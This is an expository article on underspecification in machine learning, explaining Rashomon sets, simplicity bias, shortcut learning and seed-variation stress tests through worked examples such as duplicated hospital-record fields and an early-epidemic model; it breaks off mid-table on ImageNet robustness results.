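# Underspecification in machine learning: what training objectives leave open, and the consequences for robustness, explanation and fairness

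## What a training objective fixes and what it leaves open

Machine learning derives a rule from examples instead of having a person write it. In supervised learning, the most common form, each example pairs an input with a label, which is the answer the model should give. The input might be a photograph of a mole and the label a diagnosis, or the input might be a loan application and the label whether the borrower repaid. A training program adjusts the model until its outputs closely match the labels, and the developers then test the model on examples they kept out of training.

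A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models that score about equally well on the same evaluation. These models may still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, rely on different parts of the input, or make their mistakes on different people. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) made this use of the word common. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) later defined underspecification as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those their procedure enforces.

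### Average loss and the held-out test

Seen from outside, a trained model is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). The word "predictor" refers to a model in this sense, whatever goes on inside it. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how far the output lies from the label y. For numerical labels a common choice is the squared error, (f(x) − y)². With n training examples, the standard objective is to make the average loss small:

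R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, describe the usual workflow. Developers split their data at random into training and validation parts. They choose a class of models, such as neural networks with a certain layout, and run an optimiser that searches the class for settings with low average loss on the training part. They then use the validation error to revise the layout and other choices by trial and error. The whole procedure is a pipeline, which the journal version of the Google study (2022) defines as everything done to train and validate a predictor.

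A flexible model can memorise its training examples, so a low training loss by itself is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. The aim is a low expected loss on new examples from the same source, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. A held-out test estimates R(f) by averaging the loss over examples not used in training. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the accuracy measured on 10,000 test examples has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. A test of this size can hardly rank two classifiers whose accuracy differs by 0.1 percentage points and whose mistakes fall on different examples.

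So it makes sense to speak of all the predictors that are good enough. Given a class F of predictors and a tolerance ε, the near-optimal set is

F(ε) = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R(best) + ε }

where R(best) is the lowest expected loss in the class. Much of the literature calls it the Rashomon set, and definitions vary in detail. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) uses the average loss on the data in place of the expected loss. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) measures the tolerance from a reference model with satisfactory performance, which is convenient because nobody knows the true minimum for a large network. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, object that a single loss is too narrow a criterion, and they count two models as equivalent only if the models are close on every metric that the developers use for selection.

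The near-optimal set depends on the class of models and the source of data, whereas underspecification is a property of the whole training pipeline, which also includes an optimiser, a selection rule and a seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many distinct members of the near-optimal set. A class may contain millions of good predictors while the optimiser reaches only a few of them, and a developer who changes the optimiser changes the pipeline but not the set.

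### Two features that always agree

A small example shows most of what follows from this. A hospital record holds the same measurement in two fields, x₁ and x₂, and a model must predict a quantity y. In every training example x₂ = x₁, and the label equals them both, y = x₁. Consider linear predictors w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On the training data the output is (w₁ + w₂)x₁, which equals y exactly when the two weights add up to 1. Writing a for the second weight, the perfect predictors are

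f(x) = (1 − a)x₁ + a·x₂

for any number a whatever. Each has zero error on the training data and zero error on a held-out test from the same hospital. A million further records would leave a as free as before.

Suppose the hospital changes its software while the predictor is in use, and the second field now records something unrelated. Then x₂ is independent of x₁, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and y still equals x₁. The predictor's error is x₁ − (1 − a)x₁ − a·x₂ = a(x₁ − x₂). Because the two features are independent, their difference has variance 2, so the expected squared error is 2a².

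| a | Held-out error | Error in use | Weight on x₁ | Average error if x₂ fails only for a tenth of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | −1 | 0.8 |

Robustness depends only on a. A predictor that ignored its inputs and always answered 0 would have an error of 1 in use. Any model with a above about 0.71 would do worse than that, despite having no error on the test.

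The explanation of a prediction also depends on a. A method that credits each feature according to its weight gives x₁ all the credit when a = 0, half when a = 0.5 and none when a = 1. Each explanation correctly describes its own model, but none shows which measurement matters in the world, because all the models fit the training data equally well.

The last column concerns fairness. Suppose the second field goes wrong only for patients from one clinic, who make up a tenth of the population. The error is then 2a² for those patients and zero for everyone else, so the average over the population is 0.2a². With a = 1, the clinic's patients have an error of 2, ten times the overall average of 0.2. With a = 0 there is no gap, but the two predictors score the same on the held-out test.

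### Where the freedom comes from

In the example, the training inputs all lie on the line x₁ = x₂. The objective does not constrain the predictor off that line. One can add any function of x₁ − x₂ that is zero at zero, linear or not, without changing the predictions on the training inputs.

In *Position*, the statistician Tyler McCormick (2026) proves the general version. The proof assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, and that the class of predictors allows small local changes. For any predictor f and any small ball that does not touch the surface, one can add to f a smooth bump that is zero outside the ball. The new predictor equals f wherever data can occur but can differ from it by any amount inside the ball. Neural networks with very many weights can approximate such bumps, so the result covers them in practice.

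Larger samples do not help if they come from the same source. McCormick considers two accounts of the world that imply the same distribution of data but give different answers to some question. Any method that answers from the data must behave the same way under both, so under at least one of them it is wrong with probability at least one half, whatever the sample size.

The same paper includes a simulation, based on Gregor Mendel's pea plants, that measures the effect. McCormick trained 60 small neural networks, each with a different seed, to predict the shape and colour of offspring from the appearance of the parents. In one condition, every training example came from a cross between two round-yellow plants. The networks then had to predict the offspring of a round-yellow and a wrinkled-green plant. For the cross used, Mendel's rules give each of the four offspring types a probability of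 1/4. Even among the networks whose held-out loss was within 0.01 of the best, the predicted probabilities differed from the group's mean by a total of 0.095 on average, and that mean put nearly half the probability on round-yellow offspring. When the training data included labelled crosses between round-yellow and wrinkled-green plants, the spread fell to 0.029 and the average prediction came close to Mendel's. The simulation is a deliberately clear-cut case, since the first set of networks trained on only one pairing of parents.

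A model's behavior on inputs the training data don't cover matters only if the model will receive such inputs. Natural photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible grids of pixels, and Teney and colleagues point out that two predictors can agree on every natural image yet differ on the rest. These differences don't affect a user who supplies only photographs, but they can matter if an adversary supplies the inputs.

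A more specific problem arises when features carry the same information. Birds mostly appear in front of trees and sky and cars in front of buildings, so a classifier can reach the right label from the object or from the background. This could count as a case of uncovered inputs, though the missing ones, such as pictures of birds in streets, are easy to name and likely to turn up. Knowing that the label refers to the object takes knowledge from outside the data, and Teney and colleagues add that the opposite preference can be sensible elsewhere, since colour or texture may be the right guide for traffic signs or for some medical images. D'Amour and colleagues examine another case in genetics. Neighbouring variants in the genome are often inherited together, so several of them are nearly interchangeable as predictors of a disease. A model can use any one of them to represent its neighbours,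 and the choice may matter when the model is applied to a population with different patterns of inheritance.

The word "nearly" allows for a tolerance. Suppose the second field in the hospital record is a slightly noisy copy, x₂ = x₁ + η, where η is independent noise with variance 0.01. The error on the training distribution is now a²·0.01, so a = 0 gives the unique best predictor. But if developers treat differences in squared error of up to 0.01 as negligible, every a between −1 and 1 stays in the near-optimal set, and the error after the software change still ranges from 0 to 2.

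Noise in the labels makes it harder for a training objective to distinguish between models. When outcomes are partly random, as with loan repayment or illness, even the best predictor makes many errors, and these can hide small real differences between predictors. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that such noise leads developers to choose simpler classes of models, in which a larger fraction of the models look about equally good. On this view, noisy problems typically have many near-equal models, while tasks such as recognising a chair in a picture, where the image determines the label, may have fewer.

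*Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) seems to conflict with that. It reports that the freedom grew over the previous decade as models became more accurate, when one might have expected it to shrink, and image classifiers are among its main examples. The two observations are compatible because the freedom has more than one source. Noise makes it hard to distinguish predictors on familiar inputs, but even an image classifier that is almost perfect on those inputs can succeed by relying on the background.

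### Different weights, same function

Not all freedom in training affects behaviour. A neural network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where each hidden unit j has incoming weights wⱼ, an offset bⱼ and an outgoing weight vⱼ, and σ is a fixed function that makes the network nonlinear. The order of the terms in a sum is irrelevant, so exchanging two units together with their weights leaves every output unchanged. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 orderings. For the popular choice σ(z) = max(0, z), one can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and offset by any positive number α and divide its outgoing weight by α. The two changes cancel, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out in a few lines of algebra. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue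 many more such symmetries, including those of the attention layers in language models.

Networks related in this way are the same predictor, because they give identical outputs on all inputs, including those outside the training data. No test of their outputs could distinguish them. The number of good weight settings is therefore a poor guide to the number of distinct behaviours. Zhao and colleagues also describe a looser kind of symmetry, a change of weights that preserves the outputs on some set of data but not elsewhere. This second kind is underspecification in the strict sense, and the change of *a* in the hospital example is an instance of it.

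Teney and colleagues define the "degree of underspecification" as a ratio of volumes. The numerator is the largest collection of models that have low error in training and validation but almost always disagree with one another on data from a shifted distribution, and the denominator is the whole class of models. Reordered copies of one network make identical predictions, so the collection can include only one of them. The ratio cannot be computed exactly for any realistic network, but one can train several models with a penalty for relying on the same features and count how many still fit the data.

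### An epidemic in its first weeks

Underspecification does not require a large model. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a textbook model of an epidemic that has two unknown numbers. People are susceptible, infected or recovered. Infected people pass the disease on at a rate β per day, and they stay infectious for D days on average. If I is the number of infected people, S the number of susceptible people and N the population, then

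dI/dt = β·I·(S/N) − I/D

Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − 1/D)·I. I then grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this rate from early case counts, but they provide almost no other information about β and D.

The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give an early growth rate of 0.2 per day, with cases doubling about every three and a half days. Both would pass a test on held-out early days. The basic reproduction number, βD, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects at the start. It is 3 for the first pair and 1.4 for the second. The first epidemic eventually infects about 94% of the population, with 30% infected at once at its peak. The second infects about 51%, with a peak below 5%. A health ministry deciding how many hospital beds to prepare would want to know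 which epidemic it was facing, but it could not find out from a good fit to the early data.

Measuring how long a few dozen patients stay infectious gives an estimate of D, and the growth rate then determines the transmission rate β. Waiting also works, because the two curves separate once susceptible people become scarce, but by then the forecast is much less useful.

Case counts are ambiguous in another way, because the same counts may reflect different combinations of the number of infections and the share that doctors detect (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). A thousand confirmed cases could mean 2,000 infections with half detected, or 10,000 with a tenth detected. Collecting more counts of the same kind would not resolve this ambiguity.

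### Overfitting, wrong models and structural conflict

Models fail in use for other reasons as well, and the remedies differ.

A predictor overfits when it adapts to chance patterns in its training examples. Its training error is low and its held-out error is noticeably higher, so the standard held-out test detects overfitting. No predictor in the hospital example overfits, since all of them have zero held-out error.

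A wrong model class is one that contains no good predictor. If x₁ follows a bell curve centered on zero and y = x₁², the best straight line through the data is flat, and its squared error equals the whole variance of y. A test on held-out data also shows this. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) describes a simulation with seven input variables in which the usual statistical checks of fit did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely nonlinear. Breiman concluded that models should be judged by their predictive accuracy on fresh data. That is now standard practice, but underspecification remains a problem even when it is followed.

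Structural conflict is easy to confuse with underspecification, because in both cases a model passes the held-out test and then fails in use by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish the two with a dermatology example from Winkler and colleagues (2019). Doctors often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with surgical ink, and a classifier trained on such images came to associate the ink with cancer. The objective itself favours this shortcut, because ink is informative in those images and a predictor that ignored it would score worse.

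A variant of the two-feature example makes the contrast precise. Let y have mean 0 and variance 1, and let x₁ and x₂ each equal y plus separate noise of variance 1. The best linear predictor is (x₁ + x₂)/3, with an expected squared error of 1/3. The best linear predictor using x₁ alone is x₁/2, with an error of 1/2. Suppose that in use x₂ keeps its variance but loses its connection with y. The first predictor's error rises to 7/9, while the second's stays at 1/2. In this case, the single best linear predictor on the training distribution is the fragile one. Retraining with another seed would produce the same reliance on x₂, and a developer who wants the robust predictor must accept a worse test score. Under pure underspecification, the robust predictor scores equally well, but the pipeline has no criterion for choosing it.

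Whether a case counts as conflict or underspecification depends on the tolerance. If ink improved accuracy by only a twentieth of a point, most people would consider a predictor that ignored it near-optimal, and the case would be one of underspecification. Many real shortcuts are probably close to the border between the two.

### Origins of the idea

The underlying mathematics is old. A system with fewer independent equations than unknowns has infinitely many solutions, and the hospital records, however many there are, supply only one equation, w₁ + w₂ = 1, for two weights. Statisticians and economists call a related problem identification. The data identify a quantity if every model consistent with their distribution and the stated assumptions gives the same value for it. By 1989 the statisticians McCullagh and Nelder were warning in their textbook that data "will often point with almost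 equal emphasis on several possible models".

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the phenomenon its popular name, the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. Breiman's main example was a regression in which an analyst wants the best equation with five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations typically have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman printed three such equations, and only one variable appeared in more than one of them.

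Breiman aimed this mainly at fellow statisticians who fitted one simple model and then drew conclusions about nature from its coefficients. But in the same pages he also described training a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time from different random starting weights. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data. The Google study later retrained far larger networks with different seeds, and D'Amour admits to noticing only after finishing it that Breiman had already reported a small version of the experiment.

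The later study added the question of how models behave in use. Teney and colleagues call the Rashomon effect almost synonymous with underspecification, except that Breiman's notion does not refer to data from outside the training distribution. The related term predictive multiplicity refers to good models that give conflicting predictions for individual cases, and it applies to data from the training distribution too. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates three quantities that authors often run together: how many near-optimal models there are, how often they disagree about a case, and how often they agree on the answer while basing it on different features. A high value for one does not imply a high value for the others. In the hospital example, before the software change, there are infinitely many perfect predictors, which never disagree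 about a patient but rely on the two fields in every possible proportion.

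## What picks the model when the objective does not

When many predictors score equally well, another part of the pipeline determines which one training returns. Researchers call this influence inductive bias, which Teney and colleagues define as the properties of a learning algorithm that determine which model it returns for a given dataset and class of models. Developers choose some of these properties deliberately, such as the layout of a network. Others come from a default setting in a software library or the order in which a chip happens to add numbers.

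### Gradient descent on two identical fields

We can follow training to its end in the example of the hospital record with two identical fields. Gradient descent, the method behind most neural network training, starts from some initial weights and changes them in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves each weight in proportion to that rate, in the direction that lowers the loss. If x₁ has variance 1, the expected squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and its rate of change is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) for both weights. Every step therefore changes both weights by the same amount, and w₂ − w₁ keeps its starting value. If both weights start at 0, they stay equal, and training ends when their sum reaches 1, at w₁ = w₂ = 1/2, which is the predictor with a = 1/2.

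Of all the perfect predictors, this one has the smallest norm, meaning that the sum of its squared weights, (1 − a)² + a², is lowest at a = 1/2. The loss has no term that favors small weights. The same thing happens in any linear model that gradient descent fits to squared error from a start at zero. Each step adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights. If a perfect fit exists, only one set of weights built this way achieves it, and that set has the smallest norm.

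Other pipelines reach other values of a, though all of them have zero held-out error:

| Pipeline | a at the end | Error after the second field fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient descent from a model trained on the second field only | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient descent from zero, second field in units that make its numbers ten times larger | 0.99 | 1.96 |
| The same units, with an optimiser that uses only the sign of each rate | 0.91 | 1.65 |

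The second row is a small example of pretraining, in which developers start from a model that has already learned a related task. The earlier model's weights, 0 and 1, fit the new data perfectly, so the gradient is zero and training changes nothing. In the rows with different units, a is the share of the prediction that passes through the second field. Because that field has larger numbers, gradient descent changes the second weight ten times as fast as the first, and 100/101 of the prediction ends up passing through the second field. With an optimiser that moves both weights by equal amounts, a simplified relative of Adam, the share is 10/11.

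When the second field is a slightly noisy copy of the first, the predictor depends on when training stops. With a noise variance of 0.01, the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + 0.01w₂², which has its only minimum at w₂ = 0. If gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and uses a step size of 0.1, then within 20 steps the weights sum to almost exactly 1, w₂ is about 0.49 and the loss is about 0.0024. Halving w₂ takes about 700 more steps. A developer who stops when the loss levels off therefore gets a predictor that relies on both fields, while a much longer run gives one that relies almost entirely on the first.

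### Starting values, random choices and hardware

The epidemic model works similarly. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. This rate changes by 1 per unit of β but by only 1/D² per unit of D, so at D = 10 gradient descent moves β a hundred times as far as D. Suppose the true growth rate is 0.2 and β starts at 0.5. If D starts at 10, training ends near β = 0.3 and D = 10. If D starts at 2, it ends near β = 0.69 and D = 2.05. These are almost the same two epidemics as before, and their peaks are very different. In the simulation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, different starting values of D also led to widely different forecasts.

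The loss of a neural network has many separate low regions, and several parts of the training procedure affect which one a run ends in. The starting weights are random because hidden units that started identical would stay identical. Each step uses a small batch of examples, so the order of the examples affects the path. Many pipelines also use dropout, which randomly switches off some units at each step.

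*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* separates these effects by training pools of 100 networks in which only one source of randomness varies. On the three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights had the largest effect. On recordings of spoken letters, for example, at the smallest batch size, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 1.2 when only the data order varied and 0.9 when only dropout varied. Varying the starting weights also often led to more disagreement about individual cases among the near-optimal networks. The sources differed less for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the standard deviation was 0.3 to 0.5 points whichever source varied.

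Fixing every seed may still not make a run repeatable. Computers round after each addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A graphics processor splits long sums among many parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. In the two-field example, the resulting differences would change a only slightly. But in a large network, they can grow over thousands of steps until two runs with the same seed end at different predictors.

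### Equal test error with random features

The two-field example has a single free number. D'Amour and colleagues also analyse a model with a great many, the random-feature model. It is a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed, so that training adjusts only the outgoing weights θ:

f(x) = θ₁σ(w₁·x) + … + θ_N σ(w_N·x)

Here each of the N random vectors wⱼ has length 1, each input x has d coordinates and length √d, and the true label is a linear function β·x without noise. When N is larger than the number n of training examples, many choices of θ fit the data perfectly. The analysis uses the θ with the smallest norm, which gradient descent reaches when it starts at zero. A new draw of the random vectors represents a new seed.

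The mathematics describes the limit in which N, n and d all grow while their ratios stay fixed. In this limit the held-out error is the same for practically every draw, because the peculiarities of so many random features average out. They do not average out of the individual predictions. Let h₁ and h₂ be the errors that two predictors from separate draws make on the same input, and let R be the mean squared error of each. Then

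E[(h₁ − h₂)²] = 2R − 2E[h₁h₂]

In the overparameterised model, the left side is close to 2R over a wide range of sizes, so E[h₁h₂] is close to zero. The two predictors make errors of the same typical size, but the errors are almost unrelated. When the model has few features relative to the number of examples, the predictors differ little.

Adding the same small vector x₀ to every test input changes the predictor's output by approximately v·x₀, for some weight vector v, and changes the correct label by β·x₀. Part of v points along β. The rest is perpendicular to β and comes from the particular random features and training examples. D'Amour and colleagues choose one predictor and point x₀ along the perpendicular part of its v. The correct labels then stay the same, but the predictor's outputs all move by the length of x₀ times the length of that perpendicular part, and its mean squared error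 rises by the square of that amount.

A predictor from another draw has a leftover part that points in a mostly different direction. The two predictors overlap slightly because they learned from the same examples. In simulations with 80 input coordinates, the shift roughly tripled the error of the targeted predictor but barely affected the error of an independent one.

The shift is small compared with a typical input, but it is adversarial because constructing it requires knowing the targeted predictor. The analysis shows that each of these equally accurate predictors has its own weak direction. It does not establish how often a change in hospital or camera would shift inputs in that direction, which is an empirical question.

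### Which cue a network uses when several would do

In the two-field example, gradient descent from zero splits the weight evenly. When one cue is simpler than another, neural networks often rely more on the simpler one. Standard training tends to arrive at simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets to study it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020).

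One of Shah and colleagues' datasets has 50 coordinates, each of which determines the label by itself. In the first coordinate, a single threshold separates the two classes. In each of the others, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. To test which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers replaced a coordinate's values with values from other examples, which broke its link with the label. This reduced the network to chance when done to the simple coordinate, but had no effect on its predictions when done to all the banded coordinates at once. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for wide networks even when there were 249 banded coordinates and only one simple one. Yet when the simple coordinate was absent, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the banded coordinates.

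The same paper proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. The data have one simple coordinate, one with three bands and many of pure noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the network classifies almost perfectly, but its weights on the banded coordinate have hardly moved from their small starting values. One class occupies the middle band and the other the two outer bands, so the coordinate has the same average in both classes and no linear trend for the network to learn in its first steps. By the time the network could learn a more complicated rule, the simple coordinate has already brought the loss close to zero.

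An image version of the experiment joins a handwritten digit to a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Shah and colleagues also made the simple coordinate less reliable, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy while each banded coordinate still allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple coordinate and reached about 95% on held-out data, even after a search over learning rates and other settings. An implicit preference can therefore lead training to a worse solution even when a better one has lower loss, as well as determine which solution it reaches when the losses are equal.

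In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation always vary together, so that any one of the four gives the correct label. In the test images, the four no longer vary together. A network that sorts only by colour scores 100% on these images when colour defines the correct label, and 33.3%, which is chance for three classes, when shape does.

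Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network from ten random starts each, and all three scored close to 100% on colour. The fully connected network and the vision transformer were at chance on everything else, while the ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, also made some use of size, shape and orientation. When the researchers let colour vary freely, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces, where two classes of ethnicity, gender and age varied together, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but much less exclusively than they had relied on colour.

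Scimeca and colleagues obtained solutions based on the other cues by training networks on all combinations of the cues with, for example, orientation as the label. These networks also fit the original training images, and a continuous path of weights with almost no training loss connects them to the colour-based networks. When training on the original images resumed from a point close to a shape-based solution, the network kept using shape, but it drifted to colour from points further away. The starting weights can therefore determine which cue the network uses, though in these experiments the usual random starts nearly always led to colour.

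The order of the cues matched their complexity, which Scimeca and colleagues estimated as the size of the smallest ResNet that could memorise the labels. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. Because this measure itself uses a neural network, the finding is close to a restatement of the claim that networks use the cues that are easy for networks to learn. The measure is still useful for prediction, since a developer could use it to rank candidate shortcuts before training the full model.

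### What can change the preference

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms the main finding and shows several ways it depends on the pipeline. The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the experiment with digits and photographs on a small fully connected network. The network got almost every example wrong when the digits were swapped, but swapping the photographs had no effect. Training with Muon, a newer optimiser designed to give more weight to less prominent features, led to the same reliance on the digits. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes related results for Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. On simple logical rules, their bias is strong enough that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy datasets.

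A network's internal design matters more than the agreement between Scimeca's three architectures suggests. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace much of the simplicity bias to ReLU, the activation function σ(z) = max(0, z). Most standard networks, including most vision transformers, use ReLU or a smooth variant of it, which may be why different architectures agree. When the researchers used an outer training loop to design new activation functions, networks with different functions learned to use different features of the same images. The new functions also improved accuracy on tabular data and regression, where the best solutions were more complex, but for ordinary image classification the loop produced functions very close to the usual ones.

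Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found another effect of architecture in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They drew handwritten digits with textured strokes, and in one condition the texture always matched the digit during training. On test images where the two conflicted, a small convolutional network gave the correct digit 3% of the time and followed the texture 90% of the time. A small attention-based network gave the correct digit 48% of the time and followed the texture 40%.

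Park and colleagues also tested whether early training has a lasting effect. They first trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs with texture overlays that matched the object no more often than chance. On images where texture and object conflicted, these classifiers chose the texture's label 7% of the time and the object's 31% of the time. After one pass through data in which the texture reliably indicated the label, they chose the texture's label 83% of the time, and after 48 passes they always did. In the two-field example, the pretrained weights persisted because they already fitted the new data. But these classifiers still recognised objects poorly, so the loss was high and using the texture reduced it quickly.

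The amount of data can change the cue too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs

L + N·e

bits, where L is the length of the rule, N the number of training examples and e the average number of bits needed per example to correct the rule's predictions. Suppose a complex rule is 1,000 bits longer than a simple one but saves 0.1 bits per example. It becomes the cheaper description beyond 10,000 examples. If it saves only 0.01 bits, the switch comes at 100,000. If both rules predict equally well, it never comes, and more data of the same kind will not move the learner away from the simple cue.

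Marty and colleagues tested this with images in which a handwritten digit's shape, its colour and a watermark all carried information about the label. As the training set grew, networks switched from using colour to using shape in one setting, and from using shape to using the watermark in another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across the settings. More data therefore helped when the robust cue was the most predictive, but hurt when the watermark was more predictive. The 95% cue in the experiment by Shah and colleagues fits this account only if their training set was below the switching point. Marty and colleagues measure the length of a rule by how quickly a network learns it, so "simple" again means simple for that kind of network.

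### Agreement between runs

The usual way to look for underspecification is to retrain a model with several seeds and compare the results. If the starting weights in the two-field example are random with a standard deviation of 0.01, a hundred runs would give values of a between about 0.48 and 0.52. After the second field failed, they would all have an error close to 0.5. The training data allow any value of a, including the robust choice a = 0, but a developer who saw only these runs might conclude that the data had fixed the model's reliance on the second field.

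The colour experiment shows the same pattern in real networks. Ten random starts gave nearly the same result, although solutions based on shape, size and orientation fit the training images equally well. Shah and colleagues found that even averaging the predictions of independently trained networks produced a model that ignored all the complex features.

Varying the seed can therefore show that the objective left a behaviour open, if runs with equal held-out scores behave differently, but it cannot show that the objective fixed the behaviour. When the runs behave alike, the objective may have favoured that behaviour, as it did with surgical ink in the skin images, or the optimiser may have reached the same one of several equally good models every time. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues call their retraining method a "conservative indicator" of what a pipeline leaves open.

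Deciding between the two explanations requires a deliberate search for a different solution. Teney and colleagues noted in 2022 that different starting weights do not always produce significantly different models. They penalised models for relying on the same features, which uncovered predictive features that standard training leaves unused. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes training repeatedly while blocking the main directions in the weights that earlier rounds used. Later rounds relied heavily on the photographs instead of the digits. They still fitted the training data almost perfectly, but their held-out error was higher, so the objective did give some support to the digits in that dataset. In the colour experiment, by contrast, the shape-based and orientation-based networks show that the training images gave no reason to prefer colour.

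Blocking directions did not make larger image classifiers more varied, so the thesis tries penalizing similar internal representations instead. It compares sets of networks by the accuracy their combined features give on a new classification task. Networks that differed only in their random starts reached 29.8%, compared with 25.1% for a single network four times as wide, which suggests that separate runs learn somewhat different features from natural images. The penalty raised accuracy to 35.7%, so the random starts had found only part of the variety that the data allowed.

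## Robustness: identical training, different behaviour under new conditions

Changing the random seed produces only some of the models that the training data allow, but even these can behave very differently under new conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* showed this in 2020 for pipelines in image recognition, medical imaging, clinical prediction, genetics and language processing.

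### Retraining and stress testing

In the study, the researchers run a complete pipeline many times, changing something arbitrary each time, usually the seed. They then confirm that the predictors have nearly equal held-out scores, because a clear difference would give a developer a reason to choose one of them. Finally, they run stress tests for behaviour that the application requires but the held-out test does not measure.

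Differences between predictors' stress-test scores are evidence of underspecification if they meet three conditions. They must be large compared with the differences in held-out scores. The held-out scores must not predict the stress-test scores, since otherwise a developer could find the robust predictors by ordinary validation. The differences must also be systematic, meaning that a predictor with a low stress-test score would also do badly on a fresh sample of the same kind.

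D'Amour and colleagues use stratified, shifted and contrastive stress tests. A stratified test divides the test examples into groups and measures performance on each, which can reveal a weakness that the average hides. A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in some chosen way, such as photographs from another camera. A contrastive test compares a predictor's outputs f(x) and f(x′), where x′ is a copy of x with one thing changed. If the change should not affect the answer, the two outputs should agree, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct label.

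In the example of the hospital record with two identical fields, whether a test reveals reliance on the second field depends on the kind of test. A stratified test on the old records shows no errors, because every predictor is perfect for every group of patients. A shifted test on records from after the software change gives an expected squared error of 2a². A contrastive test adds 1 to the second field and leaves the first alone, which changes the output by exactly a. This test also works on the old records, so it could reveal the reliance before the software changes, if someone thinks of altering the second field.

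### Fifty copies of one image classifier

The best-known experiment used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The team trained 50 copies of the classifier that differed only in the random seed. In the 2020 preprint, the copies' accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The team then tested the copies on the strongest settings of ImageNet-C, which applies artificial damage such as blur or pixelation to the same test photographs.

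They repeated the experiment with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million other images. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
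| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

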